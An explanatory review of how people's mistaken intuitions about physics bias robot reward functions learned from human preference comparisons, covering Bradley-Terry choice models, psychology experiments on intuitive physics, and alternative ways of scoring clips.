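# How inaccurate human intuitions about physics affect robot objectives learned from preferences

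## Learning a robot's objective from comparisons, and the assumption of shared physics

Preference-based reward learning gives a robot an objective without anyone having to write it down. People compare examples of the robot's behaviour and say which they prefer, and an algorithm looks for an objective that would explain their answers. The algorithm usually relies on the assumption that these people know what the robot can physically do, which is often false. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that slips on hardwood and may get stuck in a room with a hardwood floor. The living room has such a floor, so the best the robot can do is stay out of it and clean the rest of the house. An owner who does not know about the slipping sees a dirty living room and gives the run a low rating.

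A mistaken belief about the robot can also raise its rating. Gong and Zhang imagine the vacuum stuck in the living room, slowly cleaning it. An owner who believes that the vacuum cleans one room at a time may rate the run highly. In both cases the owner wants clean floors and is wrong only about the vacuum. But the algorithm receives only the ratings, so it cannot distinguish a mistaken belief from an unusual preference.

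### States, actions, dynamics and rewards

The method takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A *state* describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as the vacuum being in the hall while the living room is dirty. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as driving forward. The *dynamics*, or transition function, usually written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. On hardwood, $T$ gives a high probability that "drive forward" leaves the vacuum where it was. A *reward function*, or objective, assigns a number to each state or action, such as one point for every room that becomes clean, and the robot tries to maximise its total reward. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as a whole cleaning run, and a *clip*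 is a short recorded trajectory. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks its action in each state, such as "turn round at the edge of the hardwood".

The objective and the dynamics are separate, and the best policy depends on both. If the owner wants every room clean, a vacuum that grips hardwood should go into the living room, but one that slips should stay out. This separation is a large part of the reason for learning a reward function instead of just copying what people do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an engineer who has the reward function can optimise it again in a new setting with different dynamics. That works only if the reward function captures what the person wants, without their mistakes about the old setting.

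### From choices to behaviour

Later robotics papers still take as their starting point the procedure of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It has four steps:

1. The program takes two clips from the robot's recent trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
2. The person picks the better clip, or calls them equally good, or says that they cannot compare them. The program stores the clips with the answer and throws out the pairs that the person could not compare.
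3. A neural network fits a reward function to the stored answers, so that the clips people chose tend to score higher than the clips they passed over.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy to collect as much of the fitted reward as possible. The new policy produces new trajectories, and these supply new clips.

In these experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending about three to five seconds on each. Simulated robots learned most of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues set them from these judgments, and one learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

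Step 3 needs a *choice model*: a formula for how likely a person is to prefer one trajectory to another, given an objective. The standard one goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta G(\tau_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$. $G(\tau)$ is the score that a candidate reward function gives a trajectory, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick the trajectory with the higher score. They choose at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost never pick the lower-scoring trajectory when $\beta$ is very large. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

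Suppose the candidate reward function gives one point per clean room, and one run cleans three rooms while another cleans two. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that a person prefers the three-room run is $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) = 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4)$, or about 0.73. With $\beta = 3$, it would be 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same probabilities.

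Fitting uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. For each stored choice, the learner computes a penalty, $-\ln P$, which is small when the candidate reward function made that choice likely and large when it did not. The penalty is 0.31 if a person picks the three-room run and 1.31 if they pick the two-room run. The learner adds up the penalties over all the comparisons and adjusts the rewards to make the total as low as it can.

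Suppose the three-room run covered the hall, the kitchen and the bedroom, and the two-room run covered the hall and the living room. If owners consistently pick the two-room run, a reward of one point per room explains their choices badly. A reward that values the living room more than the kitchen and bedroom together explains them well, so the learned reward will move towards it. The owners may really value the living room that much, but owners who value all the rooms equally could make the same choices if they marked the three-room run down for missing a room they thought the vacuum could easily have cleaned.

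Researchers disagree about how the learner should compute $G$. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards inside the clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares this sum with two other scores that let the person's beliefs about the surroundings affect the choice.

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues trace learning from comparisons to work from about 2011 onwards by Akrour, Wilson, Fürnkranz and others, some of it on problems with only four degrees of freedom and hand-coded features. Robotics now uses comparisons on a much larger scale. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that build robot rewards on large pretrained models. In those that learn from comparisons, the judge is sometimes a person and sometimes a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both images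 and text. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compared runs of a real robot arm that folded shorts, moved toast onto a plate and set a table. They named their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and chose a winner on each.

Some of these methods use comparison labels that onlookers' beliefs about physics are unlikely to affect. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms. They produced most of the comparison labels by rule, ranking an expert's run above a failed attempt and a video played forwards above the same video rewound. Mistaken beliefs are a problem for methods in which people still do the judging, and perhaps for those in which a model has learned to judge as people do. More data alone does not solve this problem,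 because scale "does not remove assumptions built into labels", according to the 114-method survey.

### Where the assumption enters

Write $T$ for the true dynamics and $T_H$ for the person's *internal dynamics model*, meaning the dynamics that the person believes in. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, give the name *matched-dynamics assumption* to the premise that the two are the same:

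$$T_H = T$$

They add that researchers who rely on this premise often do not recognise that they are doing so. The premise is easy to miss because no step of the procedure states it. The record stored in step 2 contains two clips and an answer, but not what the person thought the robot could do. In step 3 the learner computes the probability of the answer given the reward function, $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid r)$. If beliefs affect choices, the right quantity is $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid r, T_H)$, and the learner can drop $T_H$ only by assuming that it matches the real physics, $T$. In step 4 the robot then pursues the fitted reward under $T$, although people made their judgements under $T_H$.

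The form of the assumption depends on the score. Some scores compare the robot's actions with the best ones available. The learner needs a transition function to work out what was available, and it uses the true one. A plain sum of rewards doesn't involve dynamics, so the learner treats people as if they judged only what was on the screen, without considering what the robot might have done instead or would do next. This also fails for the vacuum's owner, whose low rating is about a room that the robot never entered.

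When $T_H$ and $T$ differ, a learner that estimates only a reward function can account for the difference only through its reward estimate. Shaheen and colleagues describe people who avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly believe it is dangerous. The learner may conclude that these people like long routes.

Even methods that model the judge with some care can omit the judge's beliefs about physics. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have a robot arm choose which pair of trajectories to ask a person to compare, in tasks such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. They object that the Bradley–Terry model typically assumes that people answer based only on which trajectory has the higher reward. They add a term for which features a person attends to, but none for what the person believes about the arm's dynamics.

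### Noise and shared error

The choice model treats human error as random. $\beta$ allows people to pick the worse trajectory some of the time, though they are still more likely to pick the better one. Hong and colleagues call this noisy rationality. Gong and Zhang object that a person with false beliefs gives ratings that are "biased (not just noisy)". The distinction matters a great deal once there is a lot of data, because more data averages out noise but not bias.

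If trajectory A is better than trajectory B by one point and $\beta = 1$, 73 per cent of answers will favour A in the long run. The observed share will usually fall within nine percentage points of that figure with a hundred answers, and within one with ten thousand. The errors average out, so the fitted gap approaches the true gap of one point. But if everybody shares a false belief about physics that takes two points off A, A seems worse by one point and only 27 per cent of answers favour it. More answers then bring the observed share closer to 27 per cent, which makes the learner more certain that B is better even though A is.

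Carelessness has no such effect. If people press the wrong button with probability $\varepsilon$, the share of answers for A changes from $P$ to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which lies nearer to one half than $P$ does but on the same side of it, as long as people press the right button more often than the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues built an allowance of this sort into their model, a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

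The formula gives a rough test for real data, because people who judge by a reward and make only occasional, independent slips would not disagree with it more than half the time, except by luck in a small sample. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports on human comparisons for a simulated robot hand that handles a pen. People's answers contradicted the task's own reward in 60 per cent of cases in one dataset and 55 per cent in another. The paper treats this as very heavy noise, but rates above half suggest a systematic cause. People may have misjudged how the pen would move, or they may have cared about something that the task's reward leaves out, and the percentages alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

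A method can pass most tests of robustness without being evaluated on feedback from judges who are wrong about what the robot can do. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, supplies simulated judges who waver between clips of similar value, make accidental mistakes, skip questions, or give too much weight to the end of a clip. The last of these is a systematic bias, but it concerns time rather than physics. *B-Pref* notes that not knowing a judge's systematic bias could lead to poor inference. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same set of flaws to test how well its method handles imperfect feedback.

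### Other forms of feedback

Comparisons are only one way of telling a robot what it should aim for:

- A rating puts a number on a single trajectory, as the vacuum's owner did.
- A demonstration shows the robot the task, for example when a person steers the arm through it.
- A correction changes a motion that is under way, as when somebody pushes the arm away from a glass.
- Stopping the robot cuts the motion short and puts nothing in its place.

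Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the Bradley–Terry formula can cover most of these kinds of feedback if its denominator has a term for every option the person had. The main task is to specify those options. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. When the person stops the robot, they are the motion the robot had planned and the same motion frozen at the moment the person hit the switch.

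Any learner that uses the formula also makes the matched-dynamics assumption. A person demonstrating a task chooses among the motions they believe are possible, but the learner scores that choice against the motions that are actually possible. Hong and colleagues mention people who steer a robotic arm badly because they do not know its dynamics, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal. The timing of a correction can also reflect a false belief. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections from 120 people and learns from when each person stepped in as well as from what they changed. Someone who wrongly expected the arm to hit the glass would step in early, and the learner would infer that they disliked a harmless motion. Stopping the robot depends on prediction more than the other kinds of feedback do, because the person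 compares the stopped robot with what they think it would have done, and stopping it prevents anyone from finding out whether they were right.

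## What people get wrong about how things move

The matched-dynamics assumption would do little harm if people predicted motion well. Psychologists study this ability as part of *intuitive physics*, the untrained understanding people use to predict how objects move, fall and collide. Most people fail some very simple problems but do remarkably well on others that look harder. How well they do depends a lot on how many of the object's properties matter and on whether they have to predict a motion or only watch it.

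### Predicting a path

In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green published a problem about a ball that rolls out of a coiled tube. The ball moves in a straight line once it leaves the tube, because nothing pushes it sideways, but many people, including physics students, think it will keep curving (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). In 1981 the same researchers showed college students still pictures of a ball swinging on a cord and asked them to draw the ball's path if the cord were cut at various points. The ball falls in a forward curve if the cord is cut at the bottom of the swing, where the ball is moving sideways, and drops straight down if it is cut at the top, where the ball is still for an instant. Three quarters of the students got the problem wrong, as Donley and Ashcraft report in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom* (1992).

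Donley and Ashcraft gave diagrams of this kind to 156 students at Cleveland State University, some before and some after the lectures on motion in their physics course. The table gives the percentage who drew the right path.

| Problem | Right answer | Basic course, before | Basic course, after | Advanced course, before | Advanced course, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ball leaves a spiral tube | Straight line | 54 | 84.5 | 55 | 74 |
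| A moving plane drops a bomb | Forward curve | 14.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 43 |
| A ball goes over a cliff | Forward curve | 64.5 | 68.5 | 65 | 78 |
| A pendulum's cord breaks at the bottom of the swing | Forward curve | 11 | 20.5 | 23 | 62 |

The bomb and cliff problems involve the same physics, because both objects are moving forwards when they start to fall and both keep that motion. Yet in the basic course, more than four times as many students got the cliff problem right. The most common mistake on the bomb problem was to draw the bomb falling straight down, as 43 per cent of these students did before the lectures. People seem to think that a rolling ball has forward motion of its own but a bomb carried by a plane does not.

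If a robot releases an object while carrying it sideways at speed $v$ and height $h$ above the floor, the object lands a horizontal distance $v\sqrt{2h/g}$ from the release point, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre per second and a height of 80 centimetres, that is about 40 centimetres. Someone with the straight-down belief would expect the object to land directly below the release point.

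Earlier researchers had often concluded that physics courses do little to correct such beliefs. Donley and Ashcraft object that many of the comparisons behind this conclusion confused the effect of teaching with differences in who chooses to study physics. Students in the advanced course were already much better at the bomb problem before the relevant lectures. The basic course did improve answers about the tube, and the advanced course improved answers about the pendulum, but neither had a clear effect on answers about the bomb.

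People's predictions about motion don't steadily improve with age. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) asked children aged 4 to 12 and college students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. The youngest children did as well as the students, but school-age children were more likely to draw a curve instead of the correct straight line.

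### When several properties matter at once

A person can predict how a ball will fall by following only its centre of mass. Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, argued that people are fairly accurate when one property is enough for a correct answer, but that errors are widespread when they have to combine several. On this account, people use whichever property stands out and neglect the others.

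A wheel rolling down a ramp is a good example. Its acceleration is

$$a = \frac{g\sin\theta}{1 + I/(mr^2)}$$

where $\theta$ is the slope of the ramp, $m$ the wheel's mass and $r$ its radius. $I$ is its moment of inertia, which grows as more of the mass lies far from the axle. A solid disc has $I = \tfrac{1}{2}mr^2$, and a rim with all its mass at the edge has $I = mr^2$. Mass and radius cancel in both cases, so heavy and light discs reach the bottom together, and so do large and small ones. But the disc accelerates at two thirds of $g\sin\theta$ and the rim at only half of it, so the rim takes about 15 per cent longer.

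People misjudge what affects how fast a wheel rolls down a ramp. A solid disc rolls down faster than a rim, whatever their masses and radii. In *Understanding wheel dynamics*, Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990) asked people which of two wheels would reach the bottom first. Participants were unsure whether mass and radius mattered, and generally agreed that the difference between a disc and a rim did not. Bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers had similar misunderstandings. The 20 teachers could solve the problems on paper if they had time, but their immediate answers were no better than those of untrained students, according to Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*. University physics professors, whom they tested more informally, also answered much like beginners when they had to answer quickly without writing equations.

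This conflicts less with Donley and Ashcraft's results than it seems to, because their students had no time limit and none of their problems involved a rolling wheel. A physics course may teach people to work out an answer without changing what they see at a glance. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged each pair of clips within seconds, so hiring physicists instead might not help much.

People also misjudge the relative masses of colliding objects. When a moving ball hits a stationary one, the speeds and directions of the two balls afterwards determine the ratio of their masses. In Proffitt and Gilden's experiments on simulated collisions, which Proffitt and Kaiser summarise, viewers used one of two rules instead of combining speed and direction. They judged the lighter ball to be either the one that moved faster after the collision or the one that bounced back. Either rule often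 gives the right answer. When the two rules gave different answers, viewers never averaged them, and their accuracy fell to chance.

### Impetus, simulation and rules of thumb

McCloskey and Caramazza attributed the errors to a theory that people hold without having learned it. This theory resembles the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object contains a push that keeps it going and gradually runs out. A ball leaving a coiled tube would have a curved push, and a carried bomb would have none. If this is right, a person's errors on different problems should be consistent with each other, and different people should make similar errors.

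The theory fits the tube and the bomb well but the pendulum rather badly. It predicts that the ball will continue along its arc for a while and then fall. Only 11 per cent of the 1981 sample drew that path. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul analysed drawings by 32 people, none of whom drew it.

In 2013, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed a very different account, in which the mind works somewhat like the physics engine of a video game. It builds a rough model of the scene and runs it forward several times, with slightly different guesses about what the person could not see exactly. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, people would run the model and notice how often the tower fell. On this account, the physics in the model is roughly right, so errors come mainly from uncertainty. Smith and Vul applied the idea to moving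 balls the same year, with errors that build up as the ball travels. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends it to liquids.

Smith, Battaglia and Vul tested the simulation account by asking students to solve the same pendulum problem in three ways. In one task, the students watched a pendulum swing on a screen and moved a bucket to where the ball would land. In another, the bucket stayed put and they chose when to cut the cord. Neither task showed the fall, and the students learned only whether the ball had gone in. Finally, they drew the ball's path on paper, as in the 1981 study.

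For the bucket task, the model says that people aim for the place where Newton's laws would put the ball, with a spread that grows with the height of the fall:

$$S \sim \mathcal{N}\left(R,\ \sigma^2\right), \qquad \sigma = a + b\,h$$

Here $S$ is where a person puts the bucket, $R$ is the predicted landing place, $h$ is the height of the fall, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the data. The model also includes uncertainty about how far away the pendulum hangs, and therefore about how fast things should fall on the screen.

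The model's predictions correlated with the students' average answers at 0.988 when they moved the bucket and 0.998 when they cut the cord. The students made systematic errors, such as putting the bucket too near the middle of the screen, but the model reproduced most of them, because uncertainty about the scene can shift an average answer even when the physics is right. The model fitted 24 of the 32 students better than any of the cruder rules the researchers tried, including impetus. But only 7 of the 32 drew paths roughly consistent with Newton's laws, so most of those who had just used good physics to catch the ball drew its path wrongly.

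Rules of thumb are the main alternative to simulation. The encyclopedia's example is the rule that a tall tower will fall. Such a rule is quick and often works, but it fails abruptly when its one cue is misleading, as the rules for collisions did. Simulation should instead become gradually less accurate as a scene gets harder to see or takes longer to play out.

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found an error that simulation alone has trouble explaining. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely it was that one event would happen, or that two events would both happen. Sixty people consistently rated the pair as more likely than a single event for the same scene, which is impossible:

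$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

A person who ran the scene forward a hundred times and counted could not judge two events together to be more likely than the first alone, because every run with both events includes the first. A second experiment with 180 people ruled out several other explanations for this error. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the same error in some new physical tasks but not in others.

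This result is compatible with the idea that people simulate physical events, if they simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. They might leave out an object when asked about one event but include it when asked about two. The two answers would then come from different simulations, so people could judge two events together to be more likely than one of them. This would make it harder for a robot to learn from people. No transition function makes two events together more likely than one of them, so someone who makes this error cannot be getting both answers from a single internal dynamics model $T_H$.

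Recent work tends to combine the explanations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes hybrid accounts, including one by Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2025), in which people simulate some parts of a problem and use shortcuts for others, depending on the context. It finds no strong consensus on which framework is right. Experiments have trouble separating the accounts because they can make similar predictions. A simulation that simplifies the physics also produces errors, and *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be about as flexible as simulation if they covered physical behaviour in general.

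### Watching a motion instead of predicting it

Preference queries usually show people a video, so studies that use drawings may overstate the errors people make in those queries. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) asked people to choose between correct and incorrect paths for a ball leaving a curved tube. Adults chose the correct path more often when they saw the ball move than when they saw still pictures. Asking them to imagine the motion did not help.

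Watching an event can greatly improve people's judgment of it. People who draw the pendulum ball flying forward from the top of its swing will reject that motion when they see it on a screen. Proffitt and Kaiser describe a similar result with a toy boat floating in a tank with a heavy bolt on board. When the experimenter moves the bolt from the boat into the water, the water level falls, but most people predict that it will stay the same. In the demonstration, the experimenter could secretly raise or lower the water to show different outcomes. The real outcome looked right to people who watched, and the one they had predicted looked contrived. Proffitt and Kaiser think watching helps because it separates the relevant properties in time. The bolt's weight matters while it is in the boat, and only its size matters once it is in the water.

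Seeing the motion helps people much less when several properties matter and the event does not separate them. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) concluded in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments* that animation produces accurate judgements only when one property matters. Animation also stops helping when the display removes or degrades information about the motion, which could be a problem for coarse or jerky robot video.

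People can miss physically impossible changes in how fast an object spins. Proffitt and Kaiser report an experiment in which viewers watched an animated satellite open its solar panels as it turned. A real satellite would slow down, as a spinning skater does when she stretches out her arms. Viewers objected when the satellite stopped or reversed direction, but the motion looked equally natural to them whether the satellite slowed by the right amount, slowed by a wrong amount, kept the same speed or sped up.

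Even motions without rotation can look right when they are wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Paolo Bozzi found that the pendulum swing people consider most natural is slower than the real one. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found misconceptions about thrown balls, including the belief that a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand. People who watched animated throws also accepted wrong trajectories. So people may accept an unrealistic simulation as realistic and may think a correct one looks slightly off.

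These experiments mostly showed the outcome. In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues showed 33 students the pendulum swinging, stopped the picture when the cord was cut, and asked them to draw the ball's path. Another 34 saw only the final still. Seeing the swing gave people more information about the ball's speed, but it did not help them draw the right path more often. When the cord was cut at the top of the swing, seeing the motion misled them, and only 6 per cent drew the right path, against 24 per cent of those who had seen only the still.

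How much a robot's trainer has to predict depends on what they are shown. A clip of an arm dropping a cup shows where the cup lands, so the trainer doesn't have to predict it. But they have to imagine the fall if the clip ends as the gripper opens, or if they are judging a plan that nobody has seen carried out. Even a complete clip doesn't show what the robot could have done instead.

People also slightly misremember how a clip ends. Jennifer Freyd and Ronald Finke discovered in 1984 that people remember a moving object as slightly further along than it was when it vanished, an error they called *representational momentum*. In a typical test, people see a rectangle three times, turned 17 degrees further each time, and then judge whether a fourth rectangle has the same orientation as the third. They tend to say it does when it has turned another two to four degrees, but they easily notice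 a turn of the same size in the other direction. Faster motion makes the error larger. The error might make a robot that stops just short of a glass seem to have come a little closer to it, though the experiments used simple shapes and scenes rather than robots.

### From balls and wheels to robots

Almost all of this evidence concerns passive objects. A robot has motors, can correct itself, and may be much heavier or weaker than it looks. The evidence gives reason to expect that people will misjudge how robots move too, but it does not measure how large those errors are.

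Take stopping distance. A wheeled robot that brakes as hard as the floor allows will slide or roll on for

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $\mu$ measures the grip between its wheels and the floor. With $\mu = 0.5$ it needs about 10 centimetres from one metre per second and 41 from two. On a floor with half the grip, the second figure becomes 82. Speed and grip both matter, and doubling the speed quadruples the distance. If Proffitt and Gilden are right that people use one property at a time, a person who watches the speed will neglect the floor. This is a prediction from experiments on wheels and collisions, and nobody should treat it as a measured error about robots. The owner of Gong and Zhang's vacuum cleaner would be making an error of this kind, but the vacuum is a thought experiment.

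The direct evidence on hidden mass is again about objects. According to *Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes* (2016), people take weight into account when they predict how a tower will fall. The paper also notes that earlier studies of mass and collisions mostly used simple scenes with one or two objects. *When it all falls down* includes mass, hardness and friction among the properties that a mental physics engine would infer from a scene. But someone who can roughly judge a block's weight from how it moves may be much worse at judging the load on a robot arm, because the motors can hide the effect of the weight until they reach their limit.

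Smith and colleagues report that people often judge the stability of block towers accurately. Other experiments suggest that people understand balance less well when it depends on motion, as a legged robot's does. Proffitt and Kaiser report that people who watch a spinning gyroscope are amazed and do not understand why it stays up. Even the bicycle racers they questioned showed little awareness that their bicycles behaved like gyroscopes.

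People also have to guess what a robot can do before they can predict what it will do. In 2018 Kerstin Haring and colleagues used the term *form–function attribution bias* for the habit of inferring a robot's abilities from its appearance. A robot with five fingers may seem able to pick up a coin even if its fingers barely move. Appearance and labels also affect expectations about simpler objects. In one experiment on representational momentum, people misplaced a moving triangle further ahead when the experimenter called it a rocket instead of a church, although the shape's pointedness had a larger effect than its name. Because form–function attribution bias concerns abilities, it could mislead someone who would predict a robot's motion correctly if they knew what its motors could do.

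The closest thing here to evidence about a machine is a study of a simulated lunar lander game. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) used the actions of 12 players to fit a model of how they expected the lander to move. This model explained their actions better than the game's real dynamics did.

### Which errors people share

Errors that everybody shares do not average out. In the pendulum experiments, Smith and colleagues measured shared error unusually directly, by correlating each student's errors with the average errors of all the others. The correlation averaged 0.76 when students placed the bucket and 0.53 when they cut the cord, but only 0.29 for the drawings. For the drawings, it ranged from below −0.6 to almost 0.9 across students, and no single pattern of drawing fitted more than 22 per cent of the students.

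The task with the largest individual errors was also the one where errors differed most from person to person. Errors in catching were smaller but went in the same direction across people, as the simulation account predicts if most people run similar models under similar uncertainty.

People, including physics teachers, also make the larger error of neglecting how a wheel's mass is distributed. The straight-down belief varies more between people. Before the relevant lectures, only 12 per cent of the students in Donley and Ashcraft's advanced course drew the bomb falling straight down, far fewer than in the basic course. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson found that men did better than women on the curved tube problem, and physics lessons did not explain the difference. Experience can also increase an error. Pilots with thousands of flying hours showed more representational momentum than novices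 when they watched simulated landings.

Pooling answers from many people should therefore reduce the error in guessed paths, where one person's mistake may offset another's, but it will not remove the error about the wheel. A household robot that learns from one owner can't benefit from pooling, because even a belief that nobody else holds will affect all of its data in the same way.

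## How a belief about physics enters a comparison of two robot motions

A false belief about physics distorts a comparison only if the person uses it. Its effect therefore depends on what the clips leave out and how much of that the person tries to fill in. Choice models make very different assumptions about how much people fill in, and in one of them the person's beliefs about physics usually have no effect.

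### What the person has to fill in

People may need physics just to work out what happened in a clip, because video shows positions but not forces. Suppose a gripper with two rubber fingers lifts a 300-gram cup, and the coefficient of friction between rubber and cup is 0.5. Each finger has to press with about 3 newtons to stop the cup from slipping. A grip of 15 newtons could look the same on screen. Someone who wants the robot to handle cups gently has to guess the force, and the guess depends on how heavy and how slippery they think the cup is.

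Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy ask people to compare motions generated by a learned simulator, then use the answers to help correct it. Their method, Dynamics Learning from Human Feedback, relies on people's ability to spot "egregious" errors in the dynamics. That seems reasonable for a cup that passes through a table. But people who watched the animated satellite accepted wrong changes in its spin, so they might also miss an arm that swings a heavy load slightly too easily.

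A clip often ends before the consequences of the robot's motion appear, so the person judging it may imagine what comes next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, compare this to choosing between two cars by thinking about how well each will age. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same habit in people who judge unfinished pieces of reasoning. Which of two pieces they prefer may depend on how well they expect one of them to turn out. With a robot, what people expect to happen after the last frame depends partly on their internal dynamics model.

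People may also compare what the robot did with what they think it could have done, as the owner of the slipping vacuum cleaner did. A longer clip may not correct a false belief about the alternative, because it still shows only what the robot did.

People have to imagine the most when they judge a plan, because they see only a proposed path or a list of actions and must picture the whole execution, including whether the robot can follow the path at all. An animation of the plan helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

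The person's beliefs may also change during the session. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from comparisons without a separate reward model, points out that viewers can learn the dynamics from the clips and extrapolate. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling people as uncertain about the dynamics and as updating their beliefs after each clip, but their own model keeps the beliefs fixed.

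### Three ways to score a clip

The choice models in this debate differ in the score $G(\tau)$ that they put into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a clip with $N$ steps, the *partial return* is the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$G_{\text{partial}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far each action fell short of the best one available. Their score needs two more quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the robot has to start with action $a$. The *cumulative advantage* adds up the differences:

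$$G_{\text{advantage}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \left[ Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t) \right]$$

Each term is zero if the robot took a best action and negative otherwise. Knox and colleagues use the opposite sign and call the result regret.

Marklund and Van Roy's *bootstrapped return* adds the person's estimate of what is still to come to the partial return:

$$G_{\text{bootstrapped}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V_H(s_N)$$

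Here $V_H(s_N)$ is the reward the person expects after the last state. The person's estimate can be wrong, and they need not assume that the robot will act optimally.

A person can calculate $Q^*$ and $V^*$ only by using the dynamics they believe are true, $T_H$. The table shows where $T_H$ affects the score of a clip whose states and actions are all visible.

| Score | Does it depend on $T_H$? | Through which term? |
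|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | None |
| Cumulative advantage | Yes | $Q^*$ and $V^*$, at every step |
| Bootstrapped return | Yes | $V_H(s_N)$, after the last step |

Even the partial return of a plan depends on $T_H$, because the person must imagine the states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ before adding up the rewards. None of the three scores covers a person who misjudges the grip on a cup, since they all treat the states and actions in the clip as known. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that they do not deal with people who see only part of what happened.

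Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the partial return with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, while the second has the higher cumulative advantage. Knox and colleagues suspect most readers will prefer the second. This assumes readers can tell that the first car is about to crash, which requires judging its speed and braking.

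The cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return are closer than they look. If every action has one certain outcome, and the clip shows the outcomes that the person would have expected, the intermediate values cancel:

$$G_{\text{advantage}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_N) - V^*(s_0)$$

This is a bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state. When both clips start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels, so the two models predict the same choice if $V_H = V^*$.

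The condition about expected outcomes matters when the person's physics is wrong. Suppose a clip shows the vacuum trying to drive forward on hardwood but not moving. If its owner believes that driving forward moves it towards the dirt, the cumulative advantage gives the action the maximum score, even though the clip shows that it failed. The bootstrapped return instead includes the future reward expected from where the vacuum actually ended up. A real owner would probably notice the failure and either revise the belief or decide that the vacuum is broken, but neither score accounts for this.

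A bad decision can also turn out well by chance. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket, which is a bad decision even when the ticket wins. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call the right-hand side of the last equation the *change in expected return* and treat it as a separate model when outcomes are random. In their example, a van can enter a tunnel that sends it to a random exit, and it loses 50 points if it comes out at the exit with a sheep on it. The change in expected return favours the run with the better outcome, while regret favours the run with the better decisions. Unlike the bootstrapped return, the change in expected return assumes that the person knows the dynamics and can work out the best policy.

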